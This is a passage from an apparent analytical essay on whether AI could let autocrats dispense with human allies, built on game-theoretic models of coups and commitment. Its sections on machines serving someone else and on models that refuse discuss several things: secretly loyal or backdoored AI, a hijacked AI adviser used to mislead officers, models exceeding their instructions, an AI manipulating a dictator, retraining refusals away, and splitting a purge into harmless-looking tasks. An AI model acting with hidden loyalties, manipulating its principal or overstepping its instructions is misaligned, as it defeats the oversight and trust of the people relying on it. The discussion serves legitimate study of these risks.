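Officials collect taxes, run provinces and tell the capital what is happening there, but they can also obstruct, leak and resign. Xi has complained that officials carry out his directives badly or not at all, a problem that loyal AI systems might solve. Davidson and colleagues expect such systems to remove the discretion that now lets civil servants soften or resist an order. Governments also have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff, and cheap AI labour would let a leader use all these powers against his opponents.

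An AI governor would not take bribes or rebel, so the ruler would not owe it the future rewards that keep Myerson's governors honest. The high officials at court would then have one fewer governor's claim to protect.

To replace a governor, an AI system would need to notice that a harvest had failed, settle disputes between people who lie to it, and recognise when an instruction from the capital made no sense locally. By late 2026 AI could draft documents, write software and answer routine questions from the public, but no state had put it in charge of a province.

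AI has gone wrong even on narrow tasks. Amsterdam developed a system called SlimmeCheck to detect welfare fraud and tested it before relying on it. The developers found that it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch citizenship more often than others, and the city abandoned it after a series of audits. It is the only one of the six systems compared by Sania and colleagues that officials formally dismantled. An autocrat who replaced his auditors with AI would have fewer people to tell him when it was failing.

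Davidson and colleagues concede that AI systems usually know less about a situation than the people in it and are easier to fool. During the Great Leap Forward, local Chinese officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the government took grain that the villages could not spare. An AI system that relied on the same reports would have made the same mistake. To avoid it, the ruler would need sensors throughout the country, or human inspectors who had no reason to lie.

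### Production and revenue

The ruler pays his soldiers and officials with money that other people produce. Rulers who get their money from oil or minerals need their citizens less, and Davidson and colleagues think AI could have a similar effect. If a government could fund itself by taxing a few AI companies, it would no longer have a financial reason to keep its people healthy, educated and content.

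Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* illustrates how much human labour large projects have needed until now. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. Managers have had to persuade their workers that the work is worth doing, or at least acceptable, but a small group with an AI workforce would not have to persuade anyone.

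Such a workforce could be very large. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company will be able to run about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates of the human brain's computing power range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. If AI used computing power as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion systems at once. This calculation assumes, but does not show, that AI will match people at their work.

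Automation of physical work is further behind. Davidson and colleagues quote a rough estimate from 2025 that a humanoid robot cost $18 an hour to operate, and that mass production could bring this below $1. They add that robots would first have to improve a great deal to match people at every task. By late 2026 AI companies were earning large sums, but no government could do without its citizens' taxes and labour.

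A ruler who did live on AI revenue would also depend on more people than one who lives on oil. An oil well produces for years and its oil has buyers everywhere, whereas a data centre needs a steady supply of electricity, replacement parts and new software, and its owner has to find customers. One company in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so nearly every autocrat would have to buy them abroad. Like a Cold War patron, a foreign government that could cut off the supply could not easily depose the ruler, but it could leave him unable to pay the people who protect him.

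### The people behind the machines

In each of these areas, someone has to build the machines, supply their parts, update their software and authorise them to act. These people could become the ruler's new allies. Private companies supplied or helped develop four of the six systems that Sania and colleagues examined, including those in Moscow and Xinjiang.

An engineer who can switch off an automated palace guard for an hour, like a colonel who can keep his regiment in barracks, can't take power alone but can let someone else take it. The engineer may be more dangerous, because a rebel in Boix and Svolik's model needs many others to join him, while an engineer with the right access might need only one partner.

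The ruler would therefore have to promise these people a great deal, and they would have the usual reasons to doubt him. Because they would be few and work together, they would soon notice if he mistreated a colleague. But a small group is easy to watch, and their power would last only as long as nobody else could do their work. Once the ruler had learned to manage without them, the engineers would have no troops to protect them.

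The political scientist Kaire thinks something like this may already be happening in China. *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (Kaire 2026) explains that new sources of wealth let a dictator bring in new allies and weaken the old ones. Xi has put one of his closest allies in charge of the commission that oversees science and technology. The state promotes AI firms that follow his priorities and disciplines entrepreneurs who are too independent. If the people who succeed in the industry owe their success to him, they could become an alternative base of support, giving him more freedom in dealing with established elites. Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this goes.

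Mao made a similar exchange in 1966, when he relied on the army against the party, and the army soon became powerful enough to worry him. A ruler who uses AI companies against his generals might eventually have to fear the companies.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over the development of AI, so that a company's leader could eventually do without his engineers. Robots might likewise repair other robots. If so, the ruler would need technicians to run his machines for only a few years or decades. Until then, though, the engineers automating their own jobs would know what he was trying to do.

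Someone would still have to decide what the machines should do when their instructions conflict or do not cover a case. Davidson and colleagues consider letting a committee interpret the rules, but warn that the committee could stage a coup if the systems always deferred to it. The ruler could keep this power to himself and share the codes with nobody, but then the machines could get a decision only when he was awake, well and within reach. If he appointed a deputy to act while he was in hospital, he would depend on an ally.

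The argument that AI could make one-man rule possible also assumes that the ruler has much better AI than anyone else. Hadshar accepts that this may not happen. Competition between companies could keep strong models widely available, and laggards may catch up with the leader. A general with his own drones and AI advisers would be a stronger and more dangerous ally than before.

### Machines that serve someone else

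An ally who changes sides usually has to hide it from the ruler for weeks, but Davidson and colleagues fear that an AI system could hide a *secret loyalty* for years. The head of an AI company might order the company's systems to make the next generation loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on to its successors. If a government later bought these systems for its army, they would secretly serve the head of the company. A foreign intelligence service with a few people inside the company might make the systems loyal to itself in the same way.

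Researchers have already trained models to conceal their aims until certain conditions arise. In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues called this deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very hard to put a secret loyalty into a major system unnoticed. They expected both hiding and detection to improve, but worried that outside auditors would fall behind because auditors have weaker AI and less access to the training data.

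An autocrat would have to trust his machines as he now has to trust his guards. If he can't inspect them himself, he needs experts to do it, and he then depends on the experts. He could buy from several suppliers, as Davidson and colleagues recommend to democracies, so that no single company could turn the whole army against him. Rulers have long divided their forces between rival commanders for the same reason. But each supplier could then withhold something he needs.

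Hadshar told Qureshi that a well-meaning company might secretly build a kill switch into its systems in case a government used them to seize power. Audits that search for hidden loyalties to prevent companies from staging coups would, she said, also remove this protection. An autocrat's allies might welcome such a switch. Even the suspicion that one existed could make a ruler hesitate to rely on machines alone.

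A single AI system could also affect whether officers rebel. In another scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, most of a country's officers use the same AI adviser. A few plotters break into it and have it tell everyone that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Officers waiting to see what the others do will then go along with the coup. A ruler who controlled the adviser could instead convince each officer that he would be rebelling alone.

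An AI system can fail a ruler even if no one else controls it. In developers' tests, commercial AI models have sometimes gone beyond their instructions. These results are weak evidence of how a military system would behave, but they show that developers cannot yet count on advanced models to do only what they are asked.

A ruler would need his bodyguards to meet a much higher standard. Suppose that an automated guard has one chance in 10,000 each day of failing in a way that removes him from power or kills him. The risk comes to 3.6 per cent a year, or 31 per cent over ten years. Boix and Svolik's figures imply that coups removed rulers with a legislature at a rate of about 2.3 per hundred years of rule. Such a ruler would therefore face a slightly higher risk from the automated guard than he had faced from coups.

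These failures could also happen everywhere at once. Human soldiers have different doubts and make different mistakes, so one company can mutiny without the rest of the army joining it. Thousands of robots running the same software may all misread the same order. Davidson and colleagues add that if military systems share their designs, an attacker who found a few weaknesses might gain control of most of the systems.

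### Harari on capturing the ruler

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that an algorithm could take over an authoritarian regime far more easily than a democracy. He says that those at the top would only have to trust the algorithm enough. Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators* gives his reasoning. An AI would only have to manipulate one man in a regime where he decides everything, whereas an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies.

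In *Nexus* (2024), Harari imagines a dictator whose surveillance system reports that the defence minister is about to kill him and requests permission to kill the minister first. If the dictator trusts the system, it can determine which of his allies live, but if he ignores the warning and it is true, the minister may kill him.

Nobody has shown that an AI system would try to take over a state in this way. But even if the system has no aims of its own, the dictator can't tell a true warning from a mistake. The wages and punishments that influence a human adviser in Egorov and Sonin's model would have no obvious effect on a machine. Two AI systems might check each other, as two human advisers do in that model, if they came from different companies and learned from different data.

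A human ally can also rescue a ruler from an adviser he has trusted too much. The Roman emperor Tiberius withdrew to Capri in AD 26 and left Sejanus, the commander of the Praetorian Guard, to control much of what reached him from Rome. Sejanus used this position to destroy his rivals. When Tiberius turned against him in 31, he secretly gave command of the Guard to another officer, Macro, who went to Rome and had Sejanus arrested. A ruler who had replaced all his officers with one AI system would have no other officer to turn to if he came to distrust it.

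Hadshar is less confident than Harari that democratic institutions would offer protection. A court or a newspaper can oppose a manipulated president only if it has its own sources of information. She told Qureshi that once AI produces information too fast for people to follow, judges and journalists may have to rely on AI systems to decide what deserves their attention. If those systems came from the same few companies, they could mislead all the institutions on Harari's list at once.

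### Models that refuse

Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and engineers can try to make machines refuse too. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. More tentatively, they suggest that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

At least one developer, Anthropic, has adopted a rule of this kind. Its constitution for Claude, published in 2026 to describe how its models should behave, compares Claude to the many soldiers, officials and employees whose help a seizure of power has needed in the past. It asks Claude to refuse such help, even when the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether someone's power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether they are gaining it fairly, can be held to account, and act openly.

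A document of this kind sets out what the company intends, but it can't prove how a model will behave under pressure. Anthropic also says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution. Even a model that would refuse to help with a purge might not recognise one. A ruler could divide the purge into small tasks, such as summarising a minister's phone calls or drafting a transfer order, and none of them would look like an abuse of power.

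An AI that obeyed the law would offer an autocrat's allies little protection. China's legislature abolished the presidential term limit by a proper vote, and the party expelled Zhang Youxia through its own procedures, so an AI that followed Chinese law would have had no reason to object to either. The tests in Anthropic's constitution are stricter, but most autocrats would fail them every day, so a model that applied them strictly would be little help to an autocrat in governing.

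An autocrat whose AI model refused his orders would look for another. Some developers publish their models for anyone to download and retrain, and a government with capable engineers could train the refusals out. Refusal would matter most in a country where the army and civil service already relied on models that refused such orders when someone tried to seize power, because he could not replace them in time. An autocrat who is building his machine army from the beginning can choose a supplier that will not ask how he plans to use it.

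## How much automation would release a ruler from his promises

An autocrat who finds such a supplier will still get his machines a few at a time, so for some years he will command machines but still depend on people. The calculations below use the models of Boix and Svolik and of Myerson to examine what happens to his promises during those years, though none of the three applied the models to AI. The numbers are the same invented ones as before, so the results illustrate how the arguments work and are not estimates for any real country.

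### A machine guard that makes the ruler less safe

A machine force that obeys only the ruler raises his own share of power, which Boix and Svolik call *L*. The ruler in the earlier example has 0.4 of all power, needs 0.7 to govern, and keeps his promises as long as there is a council. If all the power in the country comes to 100 units, he has 40. A machine guard worth 50 units would give him 90 out of 150, or 0.6.

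| Strength of the machine guard | Ruler's own share of power (*L*) | Does he keep his promises? | Yearly risk that his allies overthrow him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | Yes | None |
| 20 | 0.50 | Yes | None |
| 50 | 0.60 | No | 37% |
| 90 | 0.68 | No | 31% |
| 100 | 0.70 | He needs no allies | None |

A guard of 50 units leaves the ruler worse protected than no guard at all, because it puts him in the unstable zone, where he is too strong to be trusted but still needs allies. He enters the zone with a guard of just over 25 units and leaves it only when the guard is as strong as everything the country had before.

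The ruler could free himself from his promises with fewer machines if they replaced his allies' troops instead of adding to his own. Replacing 30 of the 60 units he does not control would be enough, but his allies would have to let him do it. If his generals also bought machines, he would need more. For example, if he acquired 100 units and they acquired 100 between them, he would control 140 of 300, a share of 0.47, and would still keep his promises.

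The speed of automation also matters. If the ruler's share rises from 0.5 to 0.7 in one step, he skips the unstable zone. If it rises by 0.05 a year, he spends three years in the zone, with yearly risks of 40, 37 and 33 per cent, and has about a one in four chance of getting through. He may still try, because ruling alone would be worth so much more to him. The attempt is worth about 1.7, compared with 1.07 for sharing power under a council.

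Surveillance can break the bargain even if it replaces nobody. Suppose AI helps the ruler identify everyone who joined a failed rebellion, so that the expected punishment *F* rises from 0.5 to 2. As before, that cuts a rebellion's chance of success against the ruler with 0.4 from 50 to 40 per cent. With a council, the patience he needs to be trustworthy is then

(0.8 − 0.4)/(0.8 − 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.86

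His patience is 0.85, so his allies no longer believe him. His risk of facing a rebellion rises from zero to 40 per cent a year, and the value of his office falls from 1.07 to 0.98. He would be better off without the surveillance if he could convince his allies that he had given it up.

The unstable zone now begins at 0.34 instead of 0.52, but it still ends at 0.7. Even harsher punishment would eventually leave him better off, since he keeps all the benefits while he stays in power, but in this example it could never reduce his yearly risk below 30 per cent. To be safe from his allies, he would need more power of his own. Surveillance that lets him arrest plotters before they act could protect him better, but the formula does not cover it.

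### Machines in place of captains

In Myerson's example, the ruler needs a force of 30 to match his rivals. Suppose that some of the 30 are machines that fight as well as captains but need no reward or upkeep, and that his rivals still have 30 captains and no machines. On the eve of battle, his prospects are worth

*p* × (90 − wages)/(0.25 − 0.2*p*)

where *p* is his chance of winning. With 10 machines and 20 captains he wins half the time and pays 20 × 2.5 = 50 in wages, so his prospects are worth 0.5 × 40/0.15 = 133. If nobody believes his promises, he has only the 10 machines and wins 16 per cent of the time. His prospects are then worth 0.161 × 90/0.218 = 67.

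| Machines | Captains | Worth to the ruler if a strong court makes his promises credible | Worth if he fights with machines alone | Value of the court to him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 10 | 20 | 133 | 67 | 67 |
| 20 | 10 | 217 | 177 | 40 |
| 30 | 0 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

The first machines make the court more valuable to the ruler. Victory is worth more to him because he has fewer wages to pay, but he can seldom win with 10 machines alone. The court loses its value only later, as he adds more machines.

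The zero in the last row depends on his force being fixed at 30. If he could enlarge it, adding 13 captains to 30 machines would raise his prospects from 300 to 328. Extra captains would help him as long as he had fewer than about 50 machines.

Machines also weaken the court's threat because they would still fight for a ruler after his captains deserted him, when he would otherwise have no forces left. With 20 machines, he would survive an immediate challenge 35 per cent of the time. Even so, cheating would be worth only 177 to him in peacetime, compared with 433 for keeping his promises to 10 captains. The captains can therefore still believe him, whereas partial automation destroyed the allies' trust in Boix and Svolik's example. Myerson's captains are better protected because a strong court immediately brings on a challenger with a full force of 30 if the ruler cheats. If they could desert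 only at the next challenge, cheating would be worth 501 and they could not trust him.

The machines would free the ruler from the court even if they saved him no money. If each cost 2.5 a year to run, the same as a captain's wage, thirty of them would still give him prospects of at least 50. Without them, he could get prospects that good only by accepting a court that could depose him.

AI that only made fighting safer for captains would leave the ruler needing the court as much as before. If it cut a captain's cost of battle from 5 to 1, the wage would fall from 2.5 to 0.5, but every leader would then hire more captains. By Myerson's formula, the equilibrium force would grow from 30 to 150, and wages would still take 83 per cent of the revenue.

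Rivals are unlikely to remain without machines for long. If every contender has *x* of them, and each chooses the number of captains that suits him best on the eve of battle, the equilibrium number of captains is

30 − 2*x*/3

Three machines replace only two captains, because machines reduce the wage bill, which makes power more valuable, and the leaders compete for it with larger forces. With 10 machines each, leaders would still want about 23 captains each. With 30 machines each they would want 10, and with 45 they would want none.

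A leader can dispense with a court even while captains still improve his prospects. When everyone has 30 machines, a leader's prospects are worth 217 with 10 captains and 207 with machines alone. A ruler who disliked being at his captains' mercy might well accept the lower value.

### Why allies might rebel early

Like the opposition in Luo's model, allies who expect automation may fight while they can still win. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) made this argument about states, and Powell's *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004) found the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars. In one of these models, by Acemoglu and Robinson, a rich elite stages a coup during an economic crisis. The poor majority in power would lower taxes to prevent the coup, but cannot credibly promise to keep them low once the crisis and the threat of a coup have passed.

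Suppose a regime has an income of 1 a year, and both sides value next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, so all income from now on is worth 10. A fight would destroy 10 per cent of that, leaving 9. The allies would have a 60 per cent chance of winning this year, so rebelling is worth 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 to them. Next year a machine guard enters service, and they will have no chance of winning.

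To keep the allies quiet, the ruler could hand over this year's entire income, which is worth 1. From next year he could take everything by force at a cost of 10 per cent of the income, so he cannot credibly promise them more than 10 per cent a year from then on, which is worth 0.9 today. His best offer is therefore worth 1.9 to the allies, while rebelling is worth 5.4, so they rebel. Both sides would have preferred a permanent arrangement that gave the allies 56 per cent of the income. It would have been worth 5.6 to them and 4.4 to the ruler, who can expect only 3.6 from a fight. But nothing would make him honour it once he had the guard.

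Slower automation can take away all the allies' power without a fight. If their chance of winning fell by five percentage points a year for twelve years, the ruler could pay them each year for what they lost by waiting to fight. He would give them about 95 per cent of the income in the first year, 45 per cent in the twelfth, and nothing after that. The allies would not have to trust him, because he would pay them before they became weaker.

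How quickly one side can lose power before it chooses to fight depends on how much a fight would destroy. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) shows that if both sides are patient enough, the declining side will fight when its loss of power in one period, multiplied by the share of income that survives a fight, exceeds the share that a fight destroys. If a fight destroys 10 per cent of income, the declining side will fight when it would lose more than about 11 percentage points of power in one period. In his earlier article, Powell doubted that differences in economic growth shift military power between states quickly enough to cause wars in this way. A machine army could shift power faster, because one software update might give the ruler command of every unit.

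Powell also considers a state that gives up territory piece by piece. In Fearon's model, the state keeps yielding without a fight as long as each piece changes the balance only slightly. It may fight over a mountain pass whose loss would change the balance abruptly. Allies might similarly let the ruler automate one border regiment after another, but rebel when he tried to automate the capital's garrison.

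The advantage of surprise makes a peaceful outcome even harder to reach. Suppose that striking first raises either side's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. An ally who waits and is struck first then has a chance 20 points lower than if he had struck, which exceeds the limit of 11. Powell shows that in this case no division of the income can satisfy both sides. Allies who object in council to the machines also alert the ruler that they may rebel, which gives him reason to arrest them first. Even slow automation could therefore end in a coup or a purge.

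The Ottoman sultans faced this problem with human replacements. In the 1790s Selim III began to build a new European-style army, which threatened the Janissaries, the infantry corps his predecessors had relied on. The Janissaries joined a revolt in 1807. Selim disbanded the new army to calm the rebels, but they deposed him anyway, perhaps because he could have raised it again. In 1826 Mahmud II secured the loyalty of his artillery before he announced a similar force. When the Janissaries rebelled, his gunners shelled their barracks, and he abolished the corps, though he still needed the gunners. The Janissaries had other grievances too, but both revolts came before the new force was strong enough to replace them.

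Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that this explanation of war leaves out how fighting solves the commitment problem. The objection is especially relevant to a coup, because whichever ally replaces the ruler will inherit the machine programme, and the other allies will have the same reason to distrust him. They gain from rebelling only if they destroy the machines or divide control of them. Allies who expect the winner to keep the machines for himself may not join a rebellion.

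The ruler's allies could try to block automation without a coup, by withholding money, demanding machines of their own or insisting on a share in the command. The ruler might agree to stop at a certain number of machines, but his allies could hold him to this only while they could still punish him. Luo's model suggests that such an agreement is hardest to sustain when the physical limit on a ruler's power is very high, and automation would raise that limit.

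Technology might make the ruler's promise more believable. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues suggest in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) that secure hardware and cryptography may help with commitment problems. If the machine guard could not move without codes held by several allies, it would add nothing to the power the ruler controls alone. But the allies would have to be sure that he could not remove the code requirement or secretly build a second guard.

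*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines a similar promise between states: how the United States could credibly commit not to trample its adversaries if AI gave it a decisive advantage. This looks difficult, though perhaps possible, if the adversaries are very confident that the United States will gain the advantage and want to use it. The prospects are better if they are unsure. An autocrat's allies might also wait before moving against him if they doubted that the machines would work, but they can judge his intentions from how he has treated people he no longer needed.

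### What neither model contains

Both models assume that a ruler can rely on his machines once he has them. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because they can't threaten or punish a machine into compliance, and it has no sense of loyalty or honour to appeal to. This objection is serious only if machines stop following instructions, because a ruler doesn't need threats or appeals to honour to control machines that obey him.

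A ruler who cared only about income would accept a high risk that his machines would remove him. In Boix and Svolik's example, ruling alone is worth 5.3 to him and sharing power 1.07. He would prefer to share power only if the machines' chance of removing him reached 37.5 per cent a year, because his allies take 80 per cent of the benefits. A ruler who expected to die if he lost power would demand far more reliable machines.

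The models also omit succession, since their rulers stay in office until someone overthrows them. If only the ruler can command the machines, nobody can control them when he dies. If he gives an heir the codes, he creates an ally who gains from his death and has the means to bring it about. Even with complete automation, he would therefore still have to make at least one promise, to his heir, unless he did not care what happened after his death.

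Both models also leave out legitimacy. They assume that people will pay whoever holds power, but people may refuse to recognise a man who rules only through machines. In the captains example, the revenue of a ruler with 30 machines and no captains could fall from 90 to 15 before he was worse off than one who paid 30 captains. But the example covers only battles with rivals. If he also needed machines to collect every tax and guard every road, 30 might be far too few.

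### Observations that would decide the question

One view is that AI will make allies dispensable. Like Davidson and colleagues, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argue that automated forces would make rulers less dependent on soldiers and police. On the other view, a ruler would only exchange his generals for the people who control the machines. The two views lead to different expectations:

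| What to observe | If AI makes allies dispensable | If AI only changes which allies he needs |
|---|---|---|
| **Who can order the machines to act** | The ruler alone | Officers or technicians must also agree |
| **The ruler breaks a promise to those who run the machines** | The machines keep working, and he stays in power | The machines fail or stand idle, or he has to make amends |
| **Money and privileges once spent on officers** | He keeps them | They go to engineers and suppliers |
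| **Councils and ruling bodies** | He can close them without making concessions | Those who control the machines gain seats or a council of their own |
| **The ruler is seriously ill for months** | Nobody gains power over him | Whoever can command the machines in his place becomes powerful |

The second row is the best test because it shows what happens when the people who run the machines have a reason to punish the ruler. The test would have to cover several years, since machines may run for a while without repairs or new software. The first row is easier to check on paper, but formal authority may matter little if an engineer can override it.

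The number of coups would be less informative, because both views are consistent with coups increasing while the old allies can still resist and declining afterwards. Even if there were no early rebellions, that could be because the allies did not see the danger, because the ruler paid them enough to wait, or because they blocked the machines before he became strong.

Researchers could study this question before any army is fully automated. A ruler who automated his palace guard might cut the pay and influence of its former commanders while other commanders kept theirs. If he suffered no consequences, that would be early evidence that automation had released him from a promise. Researchers would also need to find out whether he had made a new promise to the people who maintained the automated guard.
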